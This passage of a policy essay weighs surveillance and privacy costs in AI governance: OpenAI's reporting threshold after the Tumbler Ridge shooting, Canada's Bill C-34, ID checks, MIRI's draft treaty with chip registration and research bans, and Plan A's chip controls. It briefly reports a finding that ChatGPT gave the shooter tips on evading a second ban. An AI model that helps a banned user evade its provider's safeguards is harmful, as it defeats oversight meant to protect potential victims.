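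The ban did not keep her off ChatGPT. Castanet's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* reports that OpenAI discovered the second account only after the police named her. In September, MobileSyrup's *Report details disturbing ways ChatGPT aided the Tumbler Ridge shooter* (2026) relayed an investigation's finding that ChatGPT had given her tips on avoiding another ban. Identity checks on every account might have linked the two, but would have required hundreds of millions of people to show identification. The checks would not have changed the decision about whether to notify the police, which concerned an account OpenAI had already found.

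After the shooting, OpenAI wrote to Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for AI, promising to get better at catching banned users who return, set up a direct contact for Canadian police, and strengthen its protocols for conversations that "cross the line into an imminent and credible risk". That wording is almost the same as the old threshold. Yet OpenAI told ministers that it would refer the same account today under its revised protocol, according to *Who Will Make Online Safety More Than A Promise?* (Bruno, 2026). OpenAI has therefore used nearly the same wording for a decision not to report and a promise to report, so users cannot tell from it what would lead the company to contact the police.

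Bruno, a cybersecurity specialist, thinks that a duty to report every disturbing conversation would threaten privacy and overwhelm the police, but that a reporting threshold outsiders cannot examine is no better. Lawsuits may change the threshold before any legislature does. On 21 September British Columbia sued OpenAI in California, alleging that it should have warned the police, and survivors and families have brought their own claims. No court has ruled on any of these claims. If companies risk large losses by staying silent but almost none by reporting someone harmless, their lawyers will advise them to report. Buterin expected liability to encourage surveillance in a similar way.

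The province's privacy commissioner has ordered OpenAI to hand over documents, including details of the shooter's interactions with its products. OpenAI has asked a court to review the order, but a user whom OpenAI reports to the police may never find out about the report and so could not challenge it.

### What Canada's bill would change

In June 2026 the Canadian government introduced *Bill C-34* (House of Commons of Canada, 2026), which would regulate social media and chatbots and create a Digital Safety Commission. The commission would issue guidelines on when companies should notify the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), but the bill does not directly order companies to report anybody. The guidelines would cover content that gives "reasonable grounds to suspect that there is a risk" of someone killing or seriously injuring another person.

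That is a much lower standard than OpenAI's in 2025, because the danger need not be imminent and a company would need only to suspect a risk. A company can volunteer the text of a conversation without a judge's approval, whereas police who wanted the same text would generally have to convince a judge that there were reasonable grounds to believe an offence was involved.

The bill would also require a chatbot to stop the conversation immediately when a user expresses suicidal thoughts or an intention to kill or seriously hurt someone, and to direct the user to a crisis service staffed by people. Software would therefore have to analyse every conversation as it happens. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or 1.2 million people a week, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. An interruption is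 far easier to defend than a report, because the user decides what to do next and the company doesn't have to tell anyone.

Supporters can point to a section under which nothing in the bill requires a company to search proactively for harmful content. But a private confession of a plan does not clearly fall within the bill's definition of harmful content, which is a list of categories such as incitement to violence and terrorist material. The bill also exempts private messages on social media and other online services, but not conversations with chatbots. The law professor Michael Geist (2026) had warned about this in March in *Why the Online Harms Act is the Wrong Way to Regulate AI*, arguing that a conversation with a chatbot resembles a private message more than a public post. An earlier bill had protected private messages because Canadians objected to a still earlier plan that encouraged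 platforms to monitor users and report them quickly to the police.

Companies would have to tell the commission what criteria they use for notifying the police and how often they do it. The public version of these plans would leave out the circumstances of each report, but Canadians could still learn much more than they know now about how often companies notify the police. The people whom companies report would gain less. When a social media company takes down certain sexual content, it would have to notify the user who posted it and reconsider if she asks. A chatbot user would get a contact person for complaints, but the chatbot provisions don't require anyone to tell her that she has been reported.

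Epoch Times' *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* argues that unclear duties and penalties of up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue would turn chatbot companies into intermediaries between users and the police. The objection is a little overstated, because the guidelines on police reports are not among the duties the bill lists for chatbot companies. But a company facing fines that large over its other duties would probably treat the commission's advice as binding. The government's legal review, the Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), lists the right against unreasonable search among the rights the bill may affect.

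The bill was still before a House of Commons committee at the start of December, when Geist (2026), in *Fixing the Safe Social Media Act*, raised concerns about how much it leaves to later regulations. After committee, it must pass both the House and the Senate. CNA's *Canada's move to rein in AI chatbots* reported in June that officials expected the bill to take up to a year to pass and the regulator another eighteen months to set up, which would put the regulator in place around the end of 2028. Until then, OpenAI decides whom to report under its own private protocol.

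### Showing identification to use a capable model

Companies also use identity checks to decide who may use an AI's more dangerous abilities. In February 2026 OpenAI introduced Trusted Access for Cyber, under which its software could send requests that looked like risky hacking work to a weaker model. Users could regain full access by verifying their identity. OpenAI has a similar programme for life-science research. The company, or a contractor that checks documents for it, holds the identity data. A flagged request prompts an identity check but does not by itself lead to a report to the government.

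A wrongly flagged researcher can therefore correct the mistake by verifying her identity, while a reported chatbot user usually has no way to correct one. But she has to give up her anonymity, which security researchers sometimes have good reasons to want, for instance when they are investigating their own government's spyware. Verification also doesn't show a company what a verified person intends. It deters criminals who fear being traced, and it makes a ban harder to evade.

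A libertarian can regard identity checks as a seller choosing its customers, but the state influences the choice. Alexander writes that the US government temporarily banned Anthropic's model Claude Fable over fears of hacking and terrorism, and allowed its return only after Anthropic promised more safeguards. Anthropic withheld a more dangerous model, Mythos, from the public on its own initiative. Identity checks may let companies release such models to some people instead of nobody. They don't affect open-weight models, which anyone with the hardware can run.

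### What bank rules cost and catch

Supporters of customer checks often compare them to banking. Alexander says his bank knows who sold him a $9.99 sandwich, and he finds it strange that people accept this but object to rules about chips. American banks must verify their customers' identities, report cash transactions above $10,000 and report transactions they consider suspicious. By law, a bank cannot tell a customer that it has filed a suspicious activity report about her, so she cannot contest it.

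In 2018 the Bank Policy Institute, an industry group, surveyed nineteen banks about their anti-money-laundering work. In one year they had spent $2.4 billion, reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed some 640,000 suspicious activity reports. At the median bank, 4 percent of reports led to any follow-up from investigators. If that share held for all nineteen, investigators followed up on about 25,600 reports, or one for every 625 alerts and roughly $94,000 spent. The banks had an interest in making the system look wasteful, and the money also paid for identity checks and cash reports. Investigators can search the reports without contacting a bank, so the 4 percent understates their use. Still, the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities worldwide seized less than 1 percent of criminal money, though nobody knows how much crime the rules deter.

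The history of these rules also gives libertarians a reason for suspicion. Congress passed the underlying law in 1970, and the $10,000 threshold stayed the same for more than half a century while prices rose about eightfold. The rule once covered only very large sums, but it came to cover the price of a used car without a vote to widen it. A fixed compute threshold would likewise cover more developers as training costs fell.

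Canada showed how suddenly a government can put customer identification to a new use. In February 2022 its government used emergency powers to make banks freeze more than 200 accounts linked to the truckers' protests in Ottawa, without court orders. Banks could act within days because they already knew who their customers were. In 2024 the Federal Court ruled that the government had acted unreasonably and had violated the right against unreasonable search. The ruling supports people who trust courts to correct abuses, but it came almost two years after the freeze.

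Public acceptance of bank rules is weak evidence that extending them would be harmless, because people who need a bank account cannot refuse the terms, and most never learn whether their bank has reported them. The comparison with banks does support Alexander's point that a register of companies renting enormous amounts of computing power would reveal less about ordinary life than a bank statement does. It does not support reporting on chatbot users, because a bank sees that a customer paid a psychiatrist, while a chatbot company may see everything the customer would have told the psychiatrist.

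### Catastrophes and ordinary crimes

Of these measures, the check on hacking and biology abilities is the most closely related to the catastrophes that AI-risk writers fear. The 2024 proposal combined a measure against hackers with a narrower one against dangerous models, and the China rule was about trade and military rivalry. OpenAI's reporting policy and Canada's bill respond to killings, suicides and the abuse of children.

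A libertarian who accepts surveillance only to prevent a catastrophe has no special reason to accept it for harms such as murder. Bostrom proposed his most drastic remedies only for threats that could devastate civilisation. Police can often investigate a murder afterwards, so it still makes sense to require individual suspicion and a judge's approval, as usual. OpenAI had individual suspicion in June 2025, and it could have referred the account to an independent reviewer bound by a published standard without anyone having to read more conversations.

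Measures against ordinary crime also reach many more people than measures aimed at large AI training runs. Almost anyone could plan a shooting, so a company looking for shooters has to scan everybody, but very few people can rent enough computing power for 10²⁶ operations. The difference is smaller for misuse, because any chatbot user could ask for help with a pathogen. Software that looks for these requests reads the same conversations as software that looks for violent threats, so a company that has installed the first for biosecurity can add the second without collecting more data.

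## MIRI's draft treaty and the policing of research

Identity checks and reporting rules apply to people who buy or use AI. In November 2025, four MIRI researchers published a draft treaty that would also control what scientists may study, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). They want the United States and China to lead a coalition that stops anyone from building a superintelligence until researchers know how to do it safely, which might take decades. Scher and colleagues think that even a 10 percent chance of extinction would justify this.

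Yudkowsky and Soares publish a version of the treaty, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They offer it as an illustration and admit that they know little international law. They do not expect governments to adopt the treaty soon, and they describe milder steps that could lead to it. Elsewhere on the website they explain that members of Congress asked them which laws would help.

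An Executive Council would run the coalition. At first its only members would be the United States and China, and each could veto any decision. A technical body under a director-general would coordinate inspections, keep the registers and propose changes to the rules.

### Why the limit is sixteen chips

Scher and colleagues would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations. Developers would need approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, and smaller runs would need no permission. Further training of existing models would have a separate limit of 10²³ operations. Nobody can recall a model whose weights are public, but governments could still stop people from substantially improving it.

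The ban starts at a hundredth of the level at which Biden's order required a report. DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train V3, so nobody could lawfully repeat that run. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had exceeded the limit. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure because nobody can predict the scale at which a model becomes dangerous. They also expect that by the time a treaty takes effect, better algorithms will produce more capable models from the same amount of computation.

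A developer who wanted to train a model in the monitored range would first have to show the technical body all the code and data. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to be at the site and approve the run in writing. An official from either country could therefore stop a university in the other from training a medium-sized model. Inspectors could not take data away, and a log would record who had looked at it. Scher and colleagues mention that the data might include health records, trade secrets and bank records. The treaty would allow the technical body to approve secure ways of reviewing such data, such as those Shavit and others have designed, but would not require any.

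Anyone with more than 16 H100-equivalents in one place, or linked to work together, would have to keep them in a declared, monitored site. Governments would register each chip's location, type and serial number within 120 days and update the register at least every 90 days. Owners would have to give two weeks' notice and get approval before moving a chip. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction. Large data centres could stay where they are, but clusters of fewer than 1,000 chips would move to shared sites. Their owners would keep title to the chips and use them remotely, as cloud customers do now.

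The limit of 16 follows from the training ban. Scher and colleagues assume that a developer runs each H100 at half its peak speed in a low-precision number format, or 990 trillion operations a second. Sixteen chips then perform 1.58 × 10¹⁶ operations a second and need about two years to reach 10²⁴ operations. The table applies the same rate to other clusters. Its last column shows when Scher and colleagues expect governments to have found and registered clusters of each size.

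| H100s | Time to reach 10²² operations | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Registered by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 seconds | 2.8 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 8 | 15 days | 4 years | Exempt |
| 1 | 117 days | 32 years | Exempt |

A limit of 100 chips would let someone finish a banned run in under four months without registering anything. With 16 chips, the run would take so long that few people would attempt it. Scher and colleagues call their assumed speed optimistic. If the chips ran at the 30 percent that Sastry and colleagues assume for the more precise format, 16 of them would need almost seven years.

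Few individuals would exceed the limit, because 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. But H100s usually come in servers of eight, so a university department or start-up would exceed it by installing a third server in the same building. Governments would also make "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales of more than one H100-equivalent, so that they could notice someone gradually assembling a large cluster.

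The smallest clusters would also be the hardest to find. The treaty requires them to be registered within 120 days, but the accompanying timetable gives governments two years to find those with 16 to 100 chips. To find them, officials could use sales records, interview the technicians who build data centres and run sting operations in which police pose as chip dealers. A small company that had never heard of the rule might break it for more than a year before anyone told it.

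On the website for *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest an even lower limit of about eight unmonitored H100s. Exceeding it with nine chips would cost at least $270,000. Scher and colleagues say their own limit might eventually have to fall to eight, which would double the time a banned training run takes from two years to four. But they estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability to a third every year, which would cancel the extra protection in less than eight months. How long either limit remains effective therefore depends much more on research progress than on the exact number of chips allowed.

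### Inspectors, spies and informants

At declared sites, inspectors would use methods such as cameras, power readings and repeated computations to confirm that nobody was training a banned model. If they could not be sure, the owner would have to switch the chips off. Armed forces and intelligence agencies would be monitored less closely, perhaps with more automated checks and fewer visits from foreign inspectors. Yudkowsky's 2023 essay allowed no exemption for armies. Scher and colleagues would also hold the military to the limit, but they admit that other owners might find its lighter monitoring unfair. Libertarians have a further reason to object, because the institutions with the most power to harm people would receive the most privacy.

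A government that suspected a hidden site in another country could request a challenge inspection. The host would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, and until then officials could search people and vehicles leaving the site. No country would receive more than 20 of these inspections a year. But the whole Executive Council would have to agree to each one, so either the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory.

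The treaty therefore depends heavily on spying. Members would promise not to interfere with one another's satellites, signals interception and cyber intelligence, as long as these followed international law, and not to hide anything from them. The wording comes from arms treaties such as the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, but most of the targets would be private companies and their staff. The technical body would also pass everything it learned, unfiltered, to Washington and Beijing, so if a start-up in Toronto registered 20 chips, both governments would know where they were.

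The treaty would protect whistleblowers much better than most existing laws. It would cover employees, contractors, suppliers and officials who reported a violation in good faith, along with relatives at risk. Members could not dismiss, prosecute or harass them, confidentiality agreements could not silence them, and other countries would offer them asylum. Scher and colleagues expect some people in a secret project to fear superintelligence and to need only a safe way to report the project, but they hesitate over paying informants because governments might see this as bribing citizens to betray their country.

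### What scientists could not study

Scher and colleagues say they are "not excited" about restricting research, but that hardware limits would fail without it. If the computation needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, then after two and a half years a single chip could do what took 16 at the start. Consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. They doubt that anyone could monitor these computers, and consider it morally undesirable to try. Matthew Barnett argued in 2023 that stopping this progress would take a police state, whereas Scher and colleagues argue that letting it continue would lead to one.

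Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years' progress. Researchers might also find a different route to AI that needs few chips. Hardware inspectors would get little warning of either development.

The restrictions would cover four kinds of work:

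- methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable, or much cheaper to train;
- ways of training across scattered computers or otherwise avoiding the limits on training runs;
- better manufacturing of AI chips;
- the design of faster or more efficient AI chips.

Some of the research restrictions would protect the treaty's checks. Prime Intellect's 2024 training run used up to 112 H100s on three continents. Seven owners with 16 H100s each would have the same number, and working together at the speed in the table, they could reach 10²⁴ operations in 104 days. The treaty would forbid them to link their chips for this, but inspectors might never notice, so Scher and colleagues would also stop research that makes such linking easier.

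A division of the technical body would sort restricted work into "controlled" research, which governments would monitor, and "banned" research, which they would prevent. No member could fund, host, supervise, teach or publish banned research. Work on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery or climate modelling, would remain legal and even be encouraged. Scher and colleagues hope the restrictions would do negligible harm outside AI but concede that they might have to be fairly broad within it. Plan A, a rival proposal, would have developers publish AI research.

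Anyone training a model in the monitored range could use only methods on an approved list. This reverses the usual rule that people may do whatever the law does not forbid. The treaty would also treat anyone who broke the training limits without permission as trying to create a superintelligence, whatever their real purpose.

### Keeping track of the people

Each country would have an agency that knew the researchers working near the restricted fields, explained the rules to them and punished violations. American and Chinese officials would interview people who had worked on restricted subjects or now worked on something close to them. Officials would also track where these people worked and place permanent auditors in some organisations, including former AI laboratories.

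Sastry and colleagues had rejected people as a point of control, partly out of respect for privacy and freedom of association. Scher and colleagues think controlling people's work might be feasible because the field is small. They estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are essential. The number of people affected would depend on what counts as "adjacent" work. The main AI conferences attract about 70,000 people, the relevant hardware companies employ about a million, and tens of millions may have some basic technical knowledge of AI.

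Interviewing each of the 5,000 for two hours a year would take six full-time interviewers, and interviewing the 70,000 would take about 80. Extending the interviews from a few companies to a whole academic field would cost almost nothing by the standards of an international agency, so any real limit on who is interviewed would have to be a legal one.

A researcher's home government could sit in on her interview to prevent misconduct. This would protect an American questioned by a Chinese official, but a Chinese scientist who knew about a secret state project would be unlikely to describe it in front of her own government. The treaty does not specify whether she could refuse to answer. Officials would summarise what they learned for the Executive Council and keep private details confidential where possible, which is hard to reconcile with the duty to give the United States and China everything.

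Scher and colleagues think that pushing dangerous research outside accepted social norms would probably have a real effect, because most researchers want to obey the law and keep a job. Governments could start with funding and publication, and could also pay researchers to do other work. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the International Science and Technology Center gave weapons scientists peaceful work so that they would not sell their skills. Paying 5,000 AI researchers a million dollars a year to do something else would cost $5 billion a year. Paying researchers to leave is the least coercive way to reduce dangerous research, but new people could take the vacant jobs, so Scher and colleagues treat incentives as an addition to penalties.

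### Nuclear secrets and free speech

The main precedent for the research ban is the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946. It makes information about designing nuclear weapons and producing their fuel secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, a doctrine known as "born secret". A private citizen who works out a bomb design from library books can be fined or imprisoned for disclosing it. Scher and colleagues mention that governments might go further with superintelligence and treat deliberate attempts to build it as a crime against humanity.

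American courts have never settled whether the born-secret doctrine is constitutional. In 1979 the government sued *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to explain how a hydrogen bomb works. A judge barred publication for about six months, but the government dropped the case once similar information had appeared elsewhere. In 1971 the Supreme Court had refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, because the government had not met the heavy burden for censoring something before publication. A treaty would not remove that burden, since the Court has held that a treaty cannot override the Bill of Rights.

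Scher and colleagues also cite export controls. American companies need a licence to share certain technologies with foreigners even inside the United States, and the government can forbid inventors to publish or use their own inventions. Until 1996 the government also treated encryption as a weapon under its arms-export rules. The encryption example is a weak argument for the policy. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, sued for the right to publish an encryption program, and in 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled that the licensing rule was an unconstitutional restraint on speech. The court withdrew the ruling to hear the case again, but the government relaxed the rule before the rehearing. Encryption now protects ordinary banking and messages, which the old controls would have made less secure.

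These cases suggest that a ban on running certain experiments would be much easier to defend in court than a ban on teaching or publishing. Governments already regulate dangerous experiments, and stopping a laboratory from using chips restricts conduct, while stopping a professor from explaining an algorithm restricts speech. Yet the treaty needs both bans, because one published method can help thousands of developers.

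The nuclear comparison is also weaker in practice. A bomb design is useless without plutonium or enriched uranium, but anyone with an ordinary server can try out an algorithm. Governments employed most of the early nuclear scientists, while AI experts are spread across companies and universities and have published openly for decades. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty. They can also point to the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists voluntarily agreed not to perform certain experiments with recombinant DNA. That agreement worked partly because the scientists drew the boundaries themselves and expected to revise them.

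### Predictable force and an uncertain boundary

Yudkowsky defends the use of state force for such a treaty in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*. He accepts the libertarian claim that government rests on violence, and says that being shot by someone in uniform does just as much damage. But he argues that people can avoid violence in a well-run state, because it comes from a short list of sources whose rules even a fairly dull person can learn. Someone who pays her taxes, for example, knows that nobody will shoot her for not paying. The rules may still be unjust, as when a lord takes two-thirds of a peasant's harvest, but living under them is better than being at the mercy of bandits.

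The argument also explains why he rejects private violence against AI companies. Attacking one executive or laboratory would frighten people without stopping the industry, because rival companies would buy the chips and other researchers would make the discoveries a few months later. Only a rule enforced everywhere, by lawful force, could work. He wants even Sam Altman to have nothing to fear except the ordinary law, with one more prohibition added.

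A commenter objected that Yudkowsky too readily equates predictable force with the state. In the English Civil War, Parliament used force against a king who was breaking established rules, while governments often act capriciously through exceptions and selective prosecution. Another commenter, from Russia, wrote that legislators in such countries write laws so that everybody breaks them and officials can punish anyone they choose. Yudkowsky had limited his claim to high-functioning states, but a treaty that must apply everywhere would also be enforced by states that do not function well, and China would be one of its two leaders.

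The limit on chips does well by Yudkowsky's standard. An owner can count her chips, look up their speed and find out whether she must register. The research ban does much worse, because it depends on phrases such as "materially advance toward ASI" (artificial superintelligence), "significantly increase" and "dramatically reduce". In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk given before the treaty appeared, Scher (2025) acknowledged that it is hard to tell benign AI work from dangerous work when checking compliance.

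Researchers also can't always know what they will find. Suppose a student is looking for a cheaper way to train software that reads X-rays, which the treaty allows, and discovers that her method halves the cost of training any language model. She may have strayed into restricted research without doing anything she could have recognised as forbidden. The treaty provides a secure channel for reporting accidental discoveries, but it does not guarantee that she would escape punishment or be able to publish the X-ray results.

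In an emergency, the director-general could also immediately change the limits on training, the size of cluster that owners must register or the definition of restricted research, so a legal project might become illegal overnight. The change would last thirty days unless the Executive Council extended it. This speed makes sense if a sudden discovery could be fatal, but it removes the advance notice on which Yudkowsky's defence relies.

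The treaty offers a partial remedy, since researchers could ask the technical body whether a project was allowed. The rule would be far more predictable if the body had to answer within a fixed time, publish its answers and stand by them. Officials could also limit punishment to people who continued after a warning. The draft includes none of these guarantees, but it doesn't prevent governments from adding them.

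Scher and colleagues worry that if the treaty banned only machine learning, researchers would race towards superintelligence by some other method. They want the rule to cover techniques nobody has invented yet, so part of its vagueness is deliberate. But researchers cannot know in advance the limits of a prohibition on unknown routes to superintelligence. Yudkowsky's distinction therefore justifies the hardware rules more convincingly than the research rules, even for someone who accepts his view of the danger.

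One commenter proposed that opponents of AI build a model capable of producing nuclear secrets and send it to the US Department of Energy for classification. If officials ruled that the weights contained restricted data, leading models would become state secrets "through the stroke of a bureaucrat's pen", without any new law. Nobody appears to have tested this in court. He meant it as a way to stop AI, but to a libertarian it shows how officials could stretch a rule written for bombs to seize a general-purpose technology.

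### The charge of tyranny

Yudkowsky cites nuclear weapons in reply to critics who say that banning superintelligence would require a worldwide tyranny. In the 1940s and 1950s, some people thought that only a world dictatorship could stop every country from getting the bomb. Governments slowed its spread for decades without making ordinary people answer to the International Atomic Energy Agency. He writes that, for nearly everyone, a ban on smuggling billions of dollars' worth of chips to build a superintelligence would add very little to what they are already forbidden to do.

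That is a fair description of what the treaty would mean for most people, but it leaves out people with $500,000 clusters and the researchers whom officials would interview. Another commenter noted that AI has a large commercial market and is easier to enter than nuclear weapons, so more people would try to evade the rules. Enforcement would then have to reach further than nuclear inspectors did. Yudkowsky's precedent refutes the claim that a ban on a dangerous technology must always end in tyranny, but it is weaker evidence about a ban that covers research.

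Scher and three colleagues concede that governments could abuse central control of AI chips, monitoring of training and lists of researchers. They reply that the present course is far more dangerous in this respect, because a private company that built an obedient superintelligence might give between one and ten people unrivalled power. Two of the four, Barnett and Scher, had been less confident earlier in 2025, when their MIRI research agenda gave a halt and a mostly unregulated industry the same "mid" score for the risk of locking in a bad regime.

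MIRI also observes that the US government already conducts extensive surveillance, including of its own citizens, inspects nuclear plants and restricts nuclear publications. These examples are meant to show that the treaty would not be unprecedented, but a civil libertarian could take them as evidence that such powers rarely go away. More persuasively, MIRI suggests narrow legal authority, openness and control by several countries as safeguards. China and the United States would have good reasons to stop each other from misusing the international body, but much less reason to care how the other treated its own researchers.

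The treaty would last indefinitely. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions once researchers have built up years of success at making AI safe, though they leave the exact conditions to governments. Amendments would need the agreement of both the United States and China, so American voters could not end the research ban just by electing a new Congress. The United States could withdraw with a year's notice, but it would first have to give up or destroy its large clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment, and other members could still attack it if they believed it was building a superintelligence.

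## Plan A and the argument over a "surveillance state"

Plan A, which appeared in July 2026, would require researchers to publish nearly all of their work, whereas MIRI's treaty would stop them from publishing some of it. The plan comes from the AI Futures Project, a US research nonprofit known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a race to build superintelligence ends in either an AI takeover or a global dictatorship. The group's *AI 2040* is another year-by-year scenario, but it describes itself as "a recommendation, not a prediction". In this scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to slow down, which delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

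Some readers called the plan an "Orwellian dystopia" or a "global panopticon", and Scott Alexander argued against them on Astral Codex Ten. Alexander co-wrote *AI 2027* and contributed some passages to the new scenario, though he is not one of its listed authors. Most of the argument has been about whether anyone could check the two governments, which under the plan could check each other without having to trust each other.

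### What the United States and China would agree

In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Alexander explains the deal in three steps. The two governments would first take joint control of the supply of new chips. They would then find existing chips, using sales records to trace those outside the largest data centres. Finally, they would move almost all of them to licensed data centres that the other side's auditors could inspect.

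According to Alexander, the AI Futures Project estimates that the governments could find 98.5 percent of existing chips. In the scenario itself, according to a consultant's summary, *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), each government is confident by the end of the first year that the other is hiding no more than about 1 percent.

Hamamoto gives 2,800 H100-equivalents as 0.001 percent of the world's computing power at that stage, which implies a total of about 280 million. The missing 1.5 percent would then equal 4.2 million H100s, nearly a hundred times the number needed to perform 10²⁶ operations in ninety days. Plan A accepts this because, by its calculations, a secret project with so small a share would need more than a decade to set off an intelligence explosion, in which AIs rapidly design better AIs.

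This tolerance would protect small owners. Companies that had bought more than 10,000 H100-equivalents would declare them first, and within a year the governments would account for every company that held more than 2,800, worth about $18 million. MIRI's registration rule would start at 16 chips. The governments would offer cash and an amnesty to anyone who came forward with the last missing chips. The amnesty implies that keeping the chips would otherwise be an offence, but the deal would work without finding every hobbyist.

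Unlike MIRI's treaty, the deal is meant to end. Alexander argues against holding AI back longer than a decade or two because arms treaties tend to collapse, secret projects eventually catch up, and better chips and algorithms would one day let a university train a dangerous AI. He writes that stopping that trend entirely could require "authoritarian-seeming interventions". The critics of 2023 had argued that an indefinite pause would lead to a police state, and Plan A responds to them by aiming to end the deal before hardware requirements fall that far.

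Whether ten years is short enough depends on how much the plan slows research. At the rate of improvement that Matthew Barnett assumed, a training run that took 43,000 H100s at the beginning would take about four after ten years. If the required computation halved only every three years, the run would still take about 4,300, and inspectors of large sites would probably notice it. Under the plan, regulators would therefore discourage new algorithms and let progress come from larger data centres, which a government can switch off, unlike an algorithm that people already know.

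Auditors can detect cheating but cannot stop it, so the plan adds two deterrents. The chips would eventually contain cryptographic software that let either government halt them at any time, and cruder switches would be used until the software was ready. Each country would also build data centres within the other's reach. Hamamoto reports that China's would be in Canada and America's in Mongolia, so a country that broke the deal would lose its own computing power. Plan A calls this mutually assured compute destruction. Buterin's switch would also stop computing on a huge scale, but it would need three international bodies and no register of owners. Under Plan A, a single foreign government could stop the machines that an American company or hospital relied on.

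### Published research and unpublished models

Plan A's rule of total research transparency would require companies to publish their algorithms, their code and records of their training runs, but not the finished weights. One supporter, in *total research transparency would be nice*, calls this the "beating heart" of the plan. Experts anywhere could point out a dangerous experiment, and a regulator who ignored them would have to do so in public. Publication would also make it hard for a company or a government to train an AI with a hidden loyalty.

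Plan A would put AI researchers under closer observation than anyone else. A public database would record everything they did with the computers in licensed research centres, and the internal records behind it would include their code and prompts. Members of the public could rent time on the same computers, and the database would log their queries too. Researchers could still publish freely, which MIRI would limit, but they could no longer try out an idea in private.

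Openness also helps cheats. Plan A estimates, very roughly, that about two-thirds of new algorithms would leak under this arrangement, compared with about a seventh if researchers worked behind a barrier they could not leave. It chooses openness because its authors fear bad regulation more than hidden projects. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement instead wanted security clearances for researchers and criminal penalties for spreading their findings. An author replied that restricting speech is generally bad and would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, but was open to the harsher version if it became politically possible and there were a way to reduce the damage.

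From 2030, Plan A would stop companies from training new open-weight models. Nobody would search for existing ones, and people could keep running them at home. In exchange, any company with enough computing power could use the published research to train a comparable model. Plan A projects that by 2035 about ten companies in three to six countries would have at least a quarter of the leading company's computing power.

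Consumer hardware would stay outside the rules at first. Plan A estimates that someone would have to link 5 to 10 percent of the world's phones and computers to train one leading model, and Alexander thinks that not even the Chinese government could do that secretly. If consumer production were on course to reach about twice its present level, which would happen in the mid-2030s at current growth rates, governments might limit it through tradable permits or require manufacturers to redesign ordinary chips so that they could not train AI. A reader of Astral Codex Ten told worried commenters that growth on that scale would be easy to check because it would show up in economic data.

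### How much use would stay private

Under zero data retention, an AI company does not keep what users send or what the AI answers. Plan A would allow this for lower-risk uses, such as ordinary chatbots, medicine and law, and only on models less capable than the best. Software would still check requests for misuse and could refuse them. Companies would have to log high-risk work, which includes building robots, making chips and research relevant to engineered pandemics. Guards would carry those logs, along with some ordinary conversations without privacy protection, to the research centres for safety researchers to study.

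The LessWrong review *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* lists worldwide caps on hardware at three levels of privacy. Up to 100,000 H100-equivalents could serve consumers with zero retention. Another 100 million could run with "probabilistic" zero retention, which presumably means companies would keep a random sample, and 100 billion could run with no such promise. An author who replied to the review did not dispute these figures.

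If hardware reached all three caps, the fully private tier would make up one millionth of the total and the probabilistic tier one thousandth. The scenario's totals are lower. Hamamoto's figures imply about 280 million H100-equivalents early in the deal and give 60 billion for 2034. The table applies the same caps to those totals, assuming that all the hardware answers requests and companies fill the more private tiers first.

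| Privacy tier | Cap (H100-equivalents) | Share of 280 million | Share of 60 billion | Share if all caps are full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero retention | 100,000 | 0.04% | 0.0002% | 0.0001% |
| Probabilistic zero retention | 100 million | 36% | 0.17% | 0.1% |
| No zero retention | 100 billion | 64% | 99.8% | 99.9% |

Privacy would shrink quickly if the caps stayed fixed while the world built more chips. Within about five years, the share of chips with any privacy protection would fall from more than a third to less than 0.2 percent.

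A small share of the hardware could still handle a lot of conversation. In early 2025, DeepSeek reported that about 1,800 H800 chips had produced 168 billion tokens, or fragments of words, in a day. At that rate, 100,000 chips could write almost 900 words a day for every person on earth. That is probably enough for people who want to ask a chatbot about an illness or a marriage, if they can accept a weaker model. It is far too little for AI agents that work all day on a company's contracts, and Hamamoto reports that in the scenario, AIs and robots do about 85 percent of all work by 2035, measured by its value. The private tier would serve personal conversations better than business, research or politics.

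### Chips and controlled drugs

Alexander distinguishes the direct harm of a regulation from the harm done by enforcing it. A ban on cocaine deprives people who enjoy the drug, and enforcing it has also brought no-knock raids and street searches. He expects the direct harm of chip rules to be a price rise of perhaps a few percent. The price of a given amount of computing falls by about 30 percent a year, so a 5 percent rise would cancel about seven weeks of that decline.

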